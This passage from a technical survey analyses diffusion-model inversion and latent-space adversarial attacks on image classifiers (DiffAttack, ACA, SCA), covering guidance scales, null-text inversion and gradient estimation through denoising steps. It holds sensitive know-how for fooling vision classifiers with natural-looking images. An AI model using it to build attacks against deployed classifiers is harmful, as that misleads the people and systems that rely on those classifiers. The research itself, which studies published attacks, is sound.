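Here $a$ is the point on the straight line, $P$ is one round of fixed-point iteration, and the weight $\lambda_k$ shrinks towards zero. The pull towards $a$ determines which solution the iteration approaches and then fades, so the limit still solves the original equation. The proof assumes that $P$ never moves two nearby latents farther apart, but the one-entry example shows that this is not guaranteed.

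*SlerpFlow* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view of curvature. It argues that the bend keeps the path among latents that correspond to realistic pictures, and is not a numerical accident. The method corrects each step along a curve and reuses the corrected velocity for the next one, so it needs no more computation than plain inversion. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because SelFix chooses among solutions the model already allows and does not straighten the model's own paths. Both papers report better reconstruction and editing on FLUX, so these results don't settle which explanation is right.

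RF-Inversion deliberately gives up some accuracy. According to *Prompt-Guided Dual Latent Steering for Inversion Problems* (2025), it blends the model's velocity with a second velocity computed from the original picture, in proportions set by a weight $\gamma$. Latents far from typical data get a stronger correction, which is meant to keep the result realistic and editable.

The iterative solvers and FreeInv are the easiest to adapt for adversarial images, since their developers have already run them on FLUX. Those experiments measured reconstruction and prompt-based editing, but not how readily a classifier's gradient can steer the recovered latents. Edit-friendly inversion does not fit the standard FLUX sampler, which adds no fresh noise and so has no noise maps to solve for.

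## How guidance scale and step count trade reconstruction against editability

DDIM inversion loses some of the picture even when inversion and denoising both use the plain conditional prediction (guidance scale $w=1$). Image editors seldom denoise at that scale because the prompt has too little influence. DiffAttack and ACA both use a higher scale for denoising. A higher scale takes the sampler off the path inversion followed, so the picture becomes easier to change but harder to recover.

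### Why a high scale magnifies the error

In the one-entry example, inversion used a prediction of 0.30 and the network predicted 0.35 on the way back. That difference of 0.05 produced an error of 0.008 in the recovered latent. Suppose the attacker now denoises at $w=7.5$, and that the network predicts 0.33 when the prompt is empty. Guidance combines the two predictions into

$$\tilde\epsilon=0.33+7.5\times(0.35-0.33)=0.48 .$$

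The mismatch with inversion is now 0.18 instead of 0.05, and the error grows to $0.949\times0.167\times0.18=0.028$.

In general, when inversion uses $w=1$ and denoising uses a scale $w$, the mismatch at one step has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\mathcal C)-\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t,\mathcal C)}_{\text{inversion error}}+(w-1)\,\underbrace{\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\mathcal C)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]}_{\text{effect of the prompt}} .$$

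In the example, the two parts are 0.05 and $6.5\times0.02=0.13$. The second part would remain even if inversion were exact, so most of the error at the first step is new. At later steps, the network receives a latent that has already drifted, and guidance multiplies the difference between its two outputs. *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models*, a 2026 paper on controlling artistic style, gives the common explanation that the guidance scale amplifies reconstruction errors, which is true of these later steps.

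Using more steps does not fix this, because smaller steps shrink only the first part. The second part does not depend on the distance between neighbouring latents, and its weights $r_t-r_{t-1}$ have the same sum however many steps the sampler takes.

### Using the same scale in both directions

*Prompt Tuning Inversion for Text-Driven Image Editing Using Diffusion Models* (Dong, Xue and colleagues, 2023) inverted pictures with Stable Diffusion at four guidance scales and denoised them at five. The table gives the PSNR of the reconstructions in decibels.

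| Scale in denoising | Inverted at 0 | at 1 | at 2.5 | at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.36 | 17.16 | 14.51 | 11.30 |
| 1 | 19.79 | 21.94 | 15.73 | 11.48 |
| 2.5 | 17.04 | 18.22 | 18.13 | 11.70 |
| 5 | 14.88 | 15.47 | 15.74 | 12.12 |
| 7.5 | 13.64 | 14.02 | 14.24 | 12.06 |

Each column peaks where the two scales are equal. With $w=1$ in both directions, the root-mean-square error is about 20 levels out of 255. Raising only the denoising scale to 7.5 increases the error to about 51. Reconstruction is still poor when the scales are equal but high, with a PSNR of only 12.12 dB at 5 in both directions. Dong and colleagues conclude that quality falls as the shared scale rises, although in their results it improves slightly between 0 and 1.

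For an attacker who has already chosen a denoising scale, the relevant comparison is within a row. When denoising at 5, inverting at 2.5 gives 15.74 dB, well above the 12.12 dB from inverting at 5. When denoising at 2.5, inverting at 1 is best by a small margin. A high scale seems to do more damage during inversion than during denoising.

The reason is that guidance also magnifies the ordinary inversion error. Let $x_{\mathcal C}$ be the change in the network's prediction between neighbouring latents with the prompt, and $x_\varnothing$ the change without it. When both directions use the same scale, the mismatch is

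$$x_\varnothing+w\,(x_{\mathcal C}-x_\varnothing).$$

If the two changes were identical, $w$ would not matter. They usually differ, and a large $w$ multiplies the difference.

Staniszewski and colleagues measured the effect on SDXL, using the same guidance scale for inversion and reconstruction. They also tested their remedy, which replaces the first 4% of inversion steps with random noise. In the table, a lower LPIPS means a closer reconstruction, and agreement is the CLIP similarity to a new prompt.

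| $w$ | LPIPS, DDIM inversion | Agreement, DDIM inversion | LPIPS, with remedy | Agreement, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.695 | 0.137 | 0.722 |
| 2 | 0.199 | 0.779 | 0.179 | 0.807 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.764 | 0.267 | 0.815 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.725 | 0.372 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.582 | 0.687 | 0.452 | 0.770 |

Raising the guidance scale $w$ from 1 to 2 makes the reconstruction worse but the edits follow the new prompt better. Above 2, plain DDIM inversion gets worse on both measures. At $w=5$ the reconstruction error is almost six times that at $w=1$, and agreement with the new prompt is slightly lower.

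The correlations left in the latent rise only from 0.166 to 0.174 over this range, so a latent can look about as noise-like as before and still regenerate the picture far less accurately. The remedy made reconstruction worse at $w=1$ but improved both measures from $w=2$ upwards. Staniszewski and colleagues suggest that strong guidance makes the early inversion steps so inaccurate that random noise does less harm than they do.

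### A scale between 0 and 1

Many editing methods denoise the inverted latent in two parallel branches. The source branch reconstructs the original image, while the target branch generates the edited one and reuses the source branch's attention maps to keep the layout. These methods usually invert at a guidance scale of $w=1$ and run both branches at 7.5. This makes the source branch's reconstruction less accurate and has no benefit, because that branch doesn't need to be editable. *SimInversion* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses one scale, $w_s$, for inversion and the source branch, and leaves only the target branch at 7.5.

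The test used PIE-Bench with 50 steps and Prompt-to-Prompt editing. With $w_s=1$, the PSNR outside the edited area rose from 17.87 to 25.75 dB, while agreement between the edited area and the new prompt fell only from 22.44 to 22.21. The PSNR outside the edited area was highest at $w_s=0.5$, where it reached 25.89 dB, compared with 24.93 dB at $w_s=0$ and 24.88 dB at $w_s=2$.

A scale below 1 can help because it averages two imperfect predictions. Qian and colleagues minimise the size of the mismatch $x_\varnothing+w(x_{\mathcal C}-x_\varnothing)$ and obtain

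$$w^*=\frac{(x_\varnothing-x_{\mathcal C})^{\top}x_\varnothing}{\|x_{\mathcal C}-x_\varnothing\|^2}.$$

If the two changes are at right angles, so that their product $x_{\mathcal C}^{\top}x_\varnothing$ is zero, this becomes

$$w^*=\frac{\|x_\varnothing\|^2}{\|x_{\mathcal C}\|^2+\|x_\varnothing\|^2},$$

which lies between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 when the changes are equally large. In that case the mismatch at $w=0.5$ is 0.71 times either change alone, while at $w=7.5$ it is 9.9 times as large.

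The right-angle assumption is doubtful because both changes come from the same network and nearly the same input. The measured gain over $w_s=1$ is only 0.14 dB, and the best value varies from picture to picture. For one picture of a person, 0.2 worked best and $w_s=1$ gave more than twice the error of $w_s=0$. For a picture of a cat, 0.8 worked best. With MasaCtrl, an editing method that normally ignores the prompt when redrawing the original, background PSNR peaked at $w_s=0.2$. A value of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable default, but the evidence doesn't show that it is optimal.

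Qian and colleagues also state that equal scales recover the source picture perfectly. Their proof assumes that inversion already has the correct prediction at the noisier latent. It therefore shows only that equal scales remove the extra error caused by guidance, and the ordinary inversion error remains.

The target branch's guidance scale trades reconstruction against editability more directly. Raising it from 7 to 8 with $w_s=0.5$ increased agreement between the whole picture and the new prompt from 25.10 to 25.26, but lowered the background PSNR from 26.00 to 25.78 dB.

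### Null-text inversion

Mokady and colleagues developed null-text inversion to combine strong guidance with faithful reconstruction. It keeps the inverted latent fixed and adjusts the embedding of the empty prompt until guided denoising follows the path recorded during inversion.

*Enhancing Text-to-Image Editing via Hybrid Mask-Informed Fusion* (2024) sets the method out as an algorithm. The first stage inverts the picture at $w=1$ and stores every latent along the way, $z_1^*,\dots,z_T^*$. The second raises the scale to 7.5 and denoises from $z_T^*$, starting with the ordinary empty-prompt embedding. At each step, gradient descent adjusts that embedding, now written $\varnothing_t$, to minimise

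$$\big\|z_{t-1}(\bar z_t,t,\mathcal C,\varnothing_t)-z_{t-1}^*\big\|^2 ,$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the current latent and $z_{t-1}(\cdot)$ is the result of one guided DDIM step. After about ten updates, the sampler takes the step with the fitted embedding and uses that embedding as the starting point for the next fit. The output is one latent, $z_T^*$, and a separate empty-prompt embedding for each step. The network's weights and the prompt's own embedding stay as they were, so an editor can still change words in the prompt.

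In the one-entry example, denoising returns exactly 1.0 if the guided prediction equals the 0.30 that inversion used. The prediction with the prompt is fixed at 0.35, so the empty-prompt prediction $e$ must satisfy

$$7.5\times0.35-6.5\,e=0.30,$$

which gives $e=0.358$. The fit has to raise it by only 0.028, from 0.33, because guidance multiplies it by $-6.5$. A real embedding influences all 16,000 or so entries of the latent at once, so the fit can't usually be exact everywhere.

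Miyake, Iohara and colleagues (2023), in *Negative-prompt Inversion*, compared 50-step reconstructions of 100 COCO photographs. DDIM inversion followed by guided denoising reached 14.05 dB, close to the 14.02 dB that Dong and colleagues found for scales of 1 and 7.5. Null-text inversion reached 26.11 dB and cut LPIPS from 0.528 to 0.075, but it took 130 seconds per photograph, against about 5 for DDIM inversion.

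Dong and colleagues instead invert at $w=0$ and fit the embedding of the prompt itself, so that it stores information about the photograph. To edit the picture, they blend this embedding with that of the new prompt, and the blending ratio becomes a second control over how much changes. According to Miyake and colleagues, *Noise Map Guidance* (2024) uses a gradient to steer the denoising path towards the inversion path. The style-control model mentioned above has an extra input for artistic style, and its developers fit the embedding for "no style change". Fitting the empty-prompt embedding as well made their results worse, so adjusting more quantities does not always help.

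DiffAttack and ACA both fit the empty-prompt embedding before they attack, which gives them a close reconstruction of the original image to start from. But the fit holds only along the path recorded during inversion. Once the attacker changes the latent, the network's predictions with and without the prompt change by different amounts, and guidance multiplies the difference. Strong guidance probably makes a small change to the latent alter the image more, which could help the attack but also makes unwanted changes more likely.

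### Negative-prompt inversion

Miyake and colleagues found that a simple substitution could replace the fitting. For the guided step to return to the recorded path, its prediction must equal the one that inversion used:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1}^*,t,\mathcal C)=w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t^*,t,\mathcal C)+(1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t^*,t,\varnothing_t).$$

If the prediction hardly changes between neighbouring latents, the left-hand side is approximately $\epsilon_\theta(z_t^*,t,\mathcal C)$. The equation then reduces to

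$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t^*,t,\varnothing_t)=\epsilon_\theta(z_t^*,t,\mathcal C),$$

and setting $\varnothing_t=\mathcal C$ solves it without any optimisation. The method therefore puts the photograph's own prompt in the place of the empty one. Image generators call text in this position a negative prompt, because guidance pushes the picture away from it.

When reconstructing an image, negative-prompt inversion uses the same embedding in both places in the guidance formula, so the bracketed difference is zero and $w$ drops out. The result is the same as denoising at $w=1$. In the one-entry example, the error is again 0.008, compared with 0.028 for unadjusted guidance and zero for a perfect null-text fit.

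Guidance returns when an editor supplies a new prompt:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\mathcal C_{\text{src}})+w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\mathcal C_{\text{edit}})-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\mathcal C_{\text{src}})\big].$$

Guidance now pushes the image from the old description towards the new one. If the photograph shows a street and the new prompt replaces "street" with "sea", the parts the two prompts share largely cancel.

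A latent attack changes the latent but keeps the prompt, so this bracket stays at zero. Negative-prompt inversion therefore gives the attacker no advantage over setting $w=1$, which is simpler. Null-text inversion, by contrast, fits embeddings that are not copies of the prompt, so guidance remains active once the latent moves.

In the COCO test, negative-prompt inversion reached a PSNR of 23.38 dB, 2.7 dB below null-text inversion. It took under 5 seconds and used about half as much memory. The difference was smaller in Qian and colleagues' comparison on PIE-Bench, where the background PSNR after editing was 26.21 dB for negative-prompt inversion and 27.03 dB for null-text inversion. The edited areas followed the new prompt about equally well with both methods.

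Some reconstructions fail badly despite these averages. In examples shown by Miyake and colleagues, people disappear or turn into someone else, a duck breaks into scattered pieces, and a ski pole goes missing. Null-text inversion reconstructed all of these pictures successfully. Miyake and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder may cause the failures with people, but null-text inversion relies on the same kind of compression, so the inexact path is a more likely cause. Such failures matter for an attack because a classifier that fails to label an image "duck" hasn't been fooled if a person can no longer recognise the duck either.

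Editing scores can mislead in a similar way, because an image that has lost most of the original has little left to conflict with a new prompt. In Miyake and colleagues' test, DDIM inversion with full guidance had the worst reconstruction but the best agreement with the new prompt, scoring 25.10 against 24.07 for null-text inversion.

### The number of steps

The number of sampling steps sets how finely the sampler divides the noise schedule, and inversion depth, which is chosen separately, is how far along that schedule the inversion goes. DiffAttack divides the schedule into 20 steps and inverts 5 of them, which takes the image about a quarter of the way to pure noise. Inverting 5 steps out of 50 would take it only a tenth of the way. Each step covers more of the schedule when there are fewer steps in total, which is why Jianqi Chen and colleagues use fewer to get "more editing space".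 Inverting 12 or 13 of 50 steps would reach a similar depth with smaller errors, but would take more than twice as much computation.

Halving the step size roughly halves both the factor $r_t-r_{t-1}$ and the change in prediction between neighbouring latents. The error of each step therefore falls to about a quarter, and since there are twice as many steps, the total error should fall to about half. This estimate assumes that inversion and sampling use the same guidance scale and that the errors simply add up.

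Real models improve more slowly than the estimate predicts. Staniszewski and colleagues found that increasing the step count from 50 to 1,000 reduced DiT's average reconstruction error from 0.052 to 0.009, about sixfold instead of the predicted twentyfold. For DeepFloyd IF, the error fell only from 0.073 to 0.044. One explanation they cite is that the path bends most sharply near the clean latent, where even small steps are too coarse.

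Changing the step count within the usual range makes only a modest difference. With $w_s=0.5$, Qian and colleagues obtained a background PSNR of 25.82 dB with 30 steps, 25.89 dB with 50 and 26.20 dB with 100. Agreement with the new prompt also rose slightly, from 25.01 to 25.30. More steps can improve both preservation and editing, which a higher guidance scale seldom does. The main drawback is the extra computing time.

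Miyake and colleagues varied the number of steps from 20 to 500 and found that negative-prompt inversion kept improving, approaching the quality of null-text inversion. With 500 steps it took 46 seconds, about a third of the time null-text inversion needed for 50. They still judged 20 or 50 steps sufficient for most purposes, because the further improvements are hard to see.

Each extra denoising step adds computation to every update of the latent. The classifier's loss depends on the finished picture, so its gradient must pass back through every denoising step to reach the latent. A step at $w=1$ needs one network evaluation, and a guided step needs two. An exact gradient through 50 guided steps therefore passes through 100 evaluations, while DiffAttack's five steps need 10. DiffAttack updates the latent 30 times, which makes 300 evaluations per picture before counting the backward passes.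 The attacker must also store or recompute each evaluation's intermediate results.

Samplers that approximate the path more accurately need fewer steps, but they do not always reconstruct better. On SDXL with 50 network evaluations, Staniszewski and colleagues compared DDIM inversion with a second-order DPM-Solver, which uses two evaluations per step to follow the curve of the path. DPM-Solver's latents had fewer correlations and gave higher agreement with a new prompt (71.2 against 69.6), but worse reconstruction (24.76 against 27.58 dB). SCA uses the related DPM-Solver++ but makes up for most of this loss with stored noise maps.

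### What the published attacks use

| Attack | Sampling steps | Guidance scale, inversion | Guidance scale, denoising | What corrects the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 20, of which 5 inverted | 0 | 2.5 | Fitted empty-prompt embeddings |
| ACA | 50, all inverted | 1 | 7.5 | Fitted empty-prompt embeddings |
| SCA | 10–20 | – | – | Stored noise maps |

SCA has no entries for guidance because the scale matters less to its reconstruction. If the attacker computes and replays the noise maps at the same scale, the maps compensate for the scale's effect on the prediction.

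DiffAttack and ACA both use a higher guidance scale for sampling than for inversion. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, DiffAttack's scales of 0 for inversion and 2.5 for sampling gave 17.04 dB, and inverting at 1 would have added about 1.2 dB. ACA's scales of 1 and 7.5 gave 14.02 dB. These reconstructions were uncorrected. Both attacks fit the empty-prompt embedding, and DiffAttack also inverts only part of the schedule, so their starting images should be much closer to the originals.

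Jianqi Chen and colleagues tested several parts of DiffAttack by removing them, with the classifier Inception-v3 as the surrogate. On average, the other classifiers correctly labelled 70.0% of the adversarial images without prompt guidance and 66.5% with it, so guidance made the attack transfer better. The researchers think the prompt directs the attack towards the labelled object. This is the best evidence for guidance in an attack that never changes the prompt, but the comparison doesn't show that a guidance scale of 2.5 is better than, say, 1.

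Adding the fitted embeddings improved FID only from 63.5 to 62.3, while inverting 5 steps instead of 10 had improved it from 97.9 to 66.7. The gain may be small because five steps leave little drift to correct. FID is also a weak test of whether each picture stayed close to its own original.

ACA took its settings from image editing, where 50 steps is a common choice. Its guidance scale of 7.5 is Stable Diffusion's default, and null-text inversion already pairs that with a scale of 1 during inversion. SCA uses 10–20 steps because its sampler is faster. Settings chosen for editing may not suit an attacker, who doesn't need the image to follow a new prompt and has to compute a gradient through every step.

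## Optimising the latent until the classifier errs

Inversion gives the attacker a latent $z_T$ from which the generator redraws the photograph. The attacker now looks for a small change $\delta$ to that latent that makes the classifier mislabel the redrawn picture. If $\Omega$ stands for the whole run of denoising steps and $\mathcal D$ for the decoder, ACA's version of the problem is

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal L\big(f(\mathcal D(\Omega(z_T+\delta))),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\kappa .$$

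$\kappa$ limits how far any entry of the latent may move. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues also require the picture to look natural, but they assume that a small enough $\delta$ ensures this. Their loss is the cross-entropy minus 0.1 times the mean squared difference between the new clean latent and the original one. Pan and colleagues leave the second term out of SCA, arguing that it does little to preserve a picture's meaning and makes the optimisation harder. DiffAttack uses the cross-entropy and two losses computed from the generator's attention maps.

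### One round of the search

Each round starts with the $\delta$ from the previous round, and the first starts with $\delta$ at zero. The sampler denoises $z_T+\delta$, and the decoder turns the result into pixels. Some pixel values may fall outside the valid range of 0 to 1, so ACA and SCA use a smooth function to push them back to the edge of that range. The function keeps a small slope outside the range, so these pixels still pass back some gradient, whereas a hard cut-off would pass back none. The slope shrinks to almost zero once a pixel is more than about one brightness level out of range.

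The surrogate classifier then labels the picture. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the cross-entropy is 0.11. If that probability drops to 0.1, the loss rises to 2.30. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the loss backwards, works out how a change in each entry of the latent would affect the loss. ACA and SCA feed this gradient into the following update:

$$g_k=\mu\,g_{k-1}+\frac{\nabla_{z_T}\mathcal L}{\|\nabla_{z_T}\mathcal L\|_1},\qquad \delta_k=\Pi_\kappa\big(\delta_{k-1}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(g_k)\big).$$

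Dividing by the $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values, puts every round's gradient on the same scale. The momentum term $g_k$ adds up the gradients so far, which stops one opposing gradient from reversing the search. Suppose the scaled gradients for one entry are 3, 2 and −4 in some unit. With $\mu=1$, the running totals are 3, 5 and 1, so the entry still rises in the third round. The sign function discards the size of each total, so every entry moves by the same amount $\eta$. The projection $\Pi_\kappa$ then limits each entry to between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. SCA uses $\eta=0.04$, $\kappa=0.1$ and ten rounds. Three steps in the same direction from 0 would take an entry to 0.12, so the projection returns it to 0.1.

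DiffAttack has no projection. It updates the latent 30 times with AdamW, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each entry, at a learning rate of 0.01. One AdamW step seldom moves an entry by much more than the learning rate, so the learning rate partly acts as a bound, limiting the total change to an entry to about 0.3. Jianqi Chen and colleagues also adapted the attack to aim at a chosen wrong label, with VGG-19 as the surrogate. In that version, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 increased success on VGG-19 from 61.4% to 99.8% but roughly doubled FID, from 74.7 to 147.2.

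All three attacks run a fixed number of rounds, continuing even after the classifier first errs. An image that barely crosses one classifier's boundary may still lie on the correct side of another's, so the extra rounds help the attack transfer, but they also lower the image's quality. Jianqi Chen and colleagues settled on 30 rounds as a compromise between attack success, image quality and running time.

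### The gradient through the denoising steps

The gradient is the expensive part of each round. The latent $z_T$ affects the loss only through the chain of cleaner latents that follow it, so the chain rule gives a product:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial z_T}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial z_0}\cdot\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_1}\cdot\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial z_2}\cdots\frac{\partial z_{T-1}}{\partial z_T}.$$

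The first factor is the gradient through the classifier and the decoder, which is comparatively cheap. Each of the others is a Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of every entry of one latent on every entry of the next. Differentiating the DDIM step gives

$$\frac{\partial z_{t-1}}{\partial z_t}=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}}\;I-\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,(r_t-r_{t-1})\,\frac{\partial\tilde\epsilon}{\partial z_t}.$$

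The first term only rescales the latent. The second contains the network's response, that is, how its noise prediction changes when the latent changes.

For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, each Jacobian has about 268 million entries. Backpropagation avoids writing out the full matrix by multiplying the incoming gradient by it one network layer at a time, which requires the intermediate values each layer computed in the forward pass. Keeping those values for every denoising step makes memory use grow in proportion to the number of steps. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* puts the memory needed for 50 steps at nearly a terabyte, more than ten times what a large graphics card holds. Zhaoyu Chen et al. and Pan et al. both conclude that an attacker cannot compute the gradient directly.

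That conclusion is too strong, because gradient checkpointing makes the exact gradient feasible, though slow, to compute. With this technique, a program stores only the latents between steps. Fifty latents of 16,384 numbers each take up about 3 MB. On the way back, the program reruns one step at a time to recover that step's intermediate values, then discards them after use. Peak memory is then close to that of a single step, and the added computation is roughly one extra forward pass through the chain. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization* gives a much higher figure, a fiftyfold increase in the computation of each backward pass at 50 steps. That figure fits a program that doesn't store the latents and has to restart from $z_T$ for every step.

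### A short chain

DiffAttack avoids most of the memory problem by inverting only five steps, and it backpropagates through all five. It also works on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, whose latents have 3,136 entries. Even so, Jianqi Chen and colleagues report that one picture takes 14 GB of memory and 29.9 seconds on an RTX 3090 graphics card, compared with 0.3 GB and 0.2 seconds for the pixel attack MI-FGSM. A chain of 50 steps at 512 by 512 pixels would have ten times as many steps and five times as many latent entries, so the stored values would take at least fifty times as much memory.

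Because the gradient passes through the network, each update accounts for how denoising will affect the change. To measure what the diffusion model contributes, Jianqi Chen and colleagues removed it and altered the pixels directly for the same number of rounds, by up to 16 levels out of 255. They used Inception-v3 as the surrogate and left out the attention loss designed to improve transfer. The pixel attack reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to zero, while the latent attack reduced it to 10.9%. Average accuracy on the other classifiers was 74.5% after the pixel attack and 66.5% after the latent attack. The latent attack is limited to larger patterns, which make it harder to fool the surrogate completely but cause errors that other classifiers share more often.

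The guidance scale also affects the gradient, since it multiplies part of the network's output. When Jianqi Chen and colleagues raised the scale from 1.0 to 2.5, the attack transferred much better and FID changed only slightly. They think a larger scale changes the latent more and so produces a larger perturbation. This comparison supports their choice of 2.5 more directly than their test with the prompt removed.

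### An invertible sampler

Direct Optimization of Diffusion Latents (DOODL), proposed in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, backpropagates an exact gradient through all 50 denoising steps. It denoises with EDICT, the sampler that updates two copies of the latent and can undo each step. DOODL stores only the final pair of latents, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps. During backpropagation, it recovers each previous pair from the inverse equations, recomputes that step's intermediate values and passes the gradient through them.

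DOODL saves memory but is slow. Each update of the latent takes 45 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, so ten updates take seven and a half minutes. Ordinary generation with 50 steps takes 6 seconds. Checkpointing would save nearly as much memory with the ordinary sampler, since the stored latents need only 3 MB. For an attacker, EDICT's exact inversion of the photograph is a better reason to use it than the memory saving.

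DOODL optimises the latent to make a picture fit a text better, show a particular species of bird or score higher for beauty. It was not designed as an attack, and it tries to avoid the changes an attacker wants, which improve a classifier's score without altering what a person sees. It therefore scores 16 crops of every picture, so that a change has to work at several positions and sizes. It also rescales the latent to its original length after each update, which keeps it typical of the noise on which the network was trained. An attacker could reverse the loss and keep the rescaling, which ACA's update lacks. But an exact gradient through a good generator may favour changes to the real content of the picture, such as turning one bird into a different species. The new label would then be correct and the attack would have failed.

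Ordinary classifier guidance uses less compute because it estimates the finished picture in one step and backpropagates through that single network evaluation. At high noise levels, this estimate looks little like the picture the full sampler produces, so the gradient can point in the wrong direction.

### A constant in place of the network

ACA runs all 50 denoising steps and gives the finished image to the classifier, but it skips those steps when backpropagating. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues justify this "skip gradient" with the noising equation. If the noise $\varepsilon$ is fixed, the derivative of $z_0$ with respect to $z_t$ is $1/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, or about 14.58 at the noisiest step. ACA multiplies the classifier's gradient by this constant and treats the result as the gradient for $z_T$.

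During denoising, however, the noise is not fixed. The sampler uses the network's prediction, which changes with the latent. Ignoring this removes the second term from every Jacobian, and the remaining terms multiply to the same constant, since $\alpha_0=1$:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_T}}\approx14.58 .$$

Any positive value of the constant would produce the same images, because the update divides the gradient by its own norm. In effect, ACA uses the classifier's gradient to work out how the clean latent should change to raise the loss, then moves the noisy latent in that direction. It ignores how denoising alters the change.

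An idealised case shows how much this can matter. Treat a change to the latent as a pattern, such as fine grain or an even shift of one channel. Suppose that clean latents vary along each pattern independently, following a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Suppose also that the network predicts the noise perfectly, that the steps are very small and that $w=1$. A change along the pattern in $z_T$ then reaches $z_0$ multiplied by

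$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{\alpha_T s^2+1-\alpha_T}} .$$

For fine grain that natural pictures seldom contain, $s$ might be 0.1, which gives a multiplier of 0.1. When $s=1$, the multiplier is 1. An even shift moves all 4,096 entries of a channel together, so its $s$ can be much larger. If the channel's average level varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.5, then $s=0.5\times\sqrt{4096}=32$ and the multiplier is 13.3. The multiplier approaches 14.58 as $s$ grows without limit.

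In this example, denoising passes on the even shift more than 100 times as strongly as the grain. The exact gradient would therefore concentrate on broad patterns. ACA's constant gives both the same weight, so the attack uses part of its allowed change on grain that denoising then removes. The numbers are only illustrative, because real latents don't follow a normal distribution and real networks are imperfect.

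Even so, the shortcut works on ACA's own sampler. ACA fooled ResNet-50, the surrogate, on 88.3% of the pictures and nine other classifiers on an average of 59.5%. If the gradient carried no useful information, ACA should fool the surrogate about as often as the others. The shortcut may work partly because each round redraws the picture and recomputes the classifier's gradient, which lets the search correct some of its earlier mistakes.

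### Estimating the response from random changes

Pan and colleagues call ACA's constant overly simplistic. SCA instead measures how the denoised result responds to small random changes:

$$\nabla_{z_T}\mathcal L\approx\frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big\langle\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial z_0},\ \Omega(z_T+\sigma u_n)-\Omega(z_T)\Big\rangle\,u_n .$$

The program first computes the gradient of the classifier's loss at the clean latent by ordinary backpropagation. It then adds a small random change $\sigma u_n$ to the noisy latent, denoises again and records how the clean latent has moved. The inner product of this movement with the gradient estimates how much the movement raises or lowers the loss. The program weights each random direction by that amount and averages over $N$ directions. NES estimates gradients in a similar way when an attacker has no access to the classifier's internals.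 Here the attacker has full access to the surrogate and uses random changes only to estimate the gradient through the denoising steps.

The method needs no backpropagation through the denoising network, so memory use stays low. Its drawbacks are $N$ extra denoising runs in every round and a noisy estimate. When $\sigma$ is small, the estimate is correct on average, but $N$ random directions cover very little of a 16,384-dimensional space. The cosine similarity between the estimate and the exact gradient is typically about $\sqrt{N/(N+16{,}384)}$, or 0.02 for ten directions and 0.24 for a thousand.

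Pan and colleagues don't report $N$, but their timings suggest it was small. SCA takes 9.85 seconds per picture on an A100, including the inversion and ten rounds of at least ten steps each. DOODL's ordinary generation would complete about 80 steps in that time on the same type of card. SCA must run faster, since its ten rounds alone need at least 100 steps, but it could hardly have tried hundreds of directions per round.

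| Method | Steps in the chain | Gradient through the steps | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 5 | Exact | 30 s per picture (RTX 3090) |
| DOODL | 50 | Exact, with an invertible sampler | 45 s per update (A100) |
| ACA | 50 | A constant | 125 s per picture (A100) |
| SCA | 10–20 | Estimated from random changes | 10 s per picture (A100) |

ACA is slow despite its shortcut, probably because it first has to fit the empty-prompt embeddings, which took Miyake and colleagues about two minutes per photograph. SCA skips this step, which likely explains much of its speed advantage.

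### Testing the constant against random estimation

Pan and colleagues also tried different ways of computing the gradient within SCA, with ViT-B as the surrogate. The table gives the percentage of pictures each classifier mislabelled.

| Gradient | ViT-B (surrogate) | DenseNet-161 | ResNet-152 | EfficientNet-b7 | PVT-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | 8.9 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 3.6 |
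| "No estimation" | 12.3 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 9.1 | 5.1 |
| ACA's constant | 59.6 | 24.3 | 22.3 | 27.5 | 19.7 |
| Random estimation | 89.0 | 57.9 | 58.0 | 57.0 | 54.0 |

On average, the attack fooled the four unseen classifiers 23% of the time with the constant and 57% with random estimation. The paper's averages are higher because they include ViT-B.

The test used SCA's own sampler, which the constant was not intended for. Pan and colleagues suspect the constant needs more than that sampler's 10–20 steps. In the paper's main comparison, ACA ran with its usual sampler and fooled ViT-B 87.7% of the time and the same four unseen classifiers 57% of the time on average, which matches SCA. But ACA's images differ much more from the originals, so equal success does not mean its gradient is equally accurate.

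The "no estimation" result is hard to explain. Pan and colleagues describe this variant as ignoring the diffusion model's sampling and optimising the latent directly with the classifier's loss. That sounds like ACA's method without the factor of 14.58. If so, the two variants should give identical images, since the update cancels any such factor. Yet one fools ViT-B 12.3% of the time and the other 59.6%. They must differ in some way that the paper does not explain, which makes the comparison harder to trust. The comparison also lacks an exact gradient, which checkpointing should make feasible for 10–20 steps.

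### Why a bound on the latent does not bound the picture

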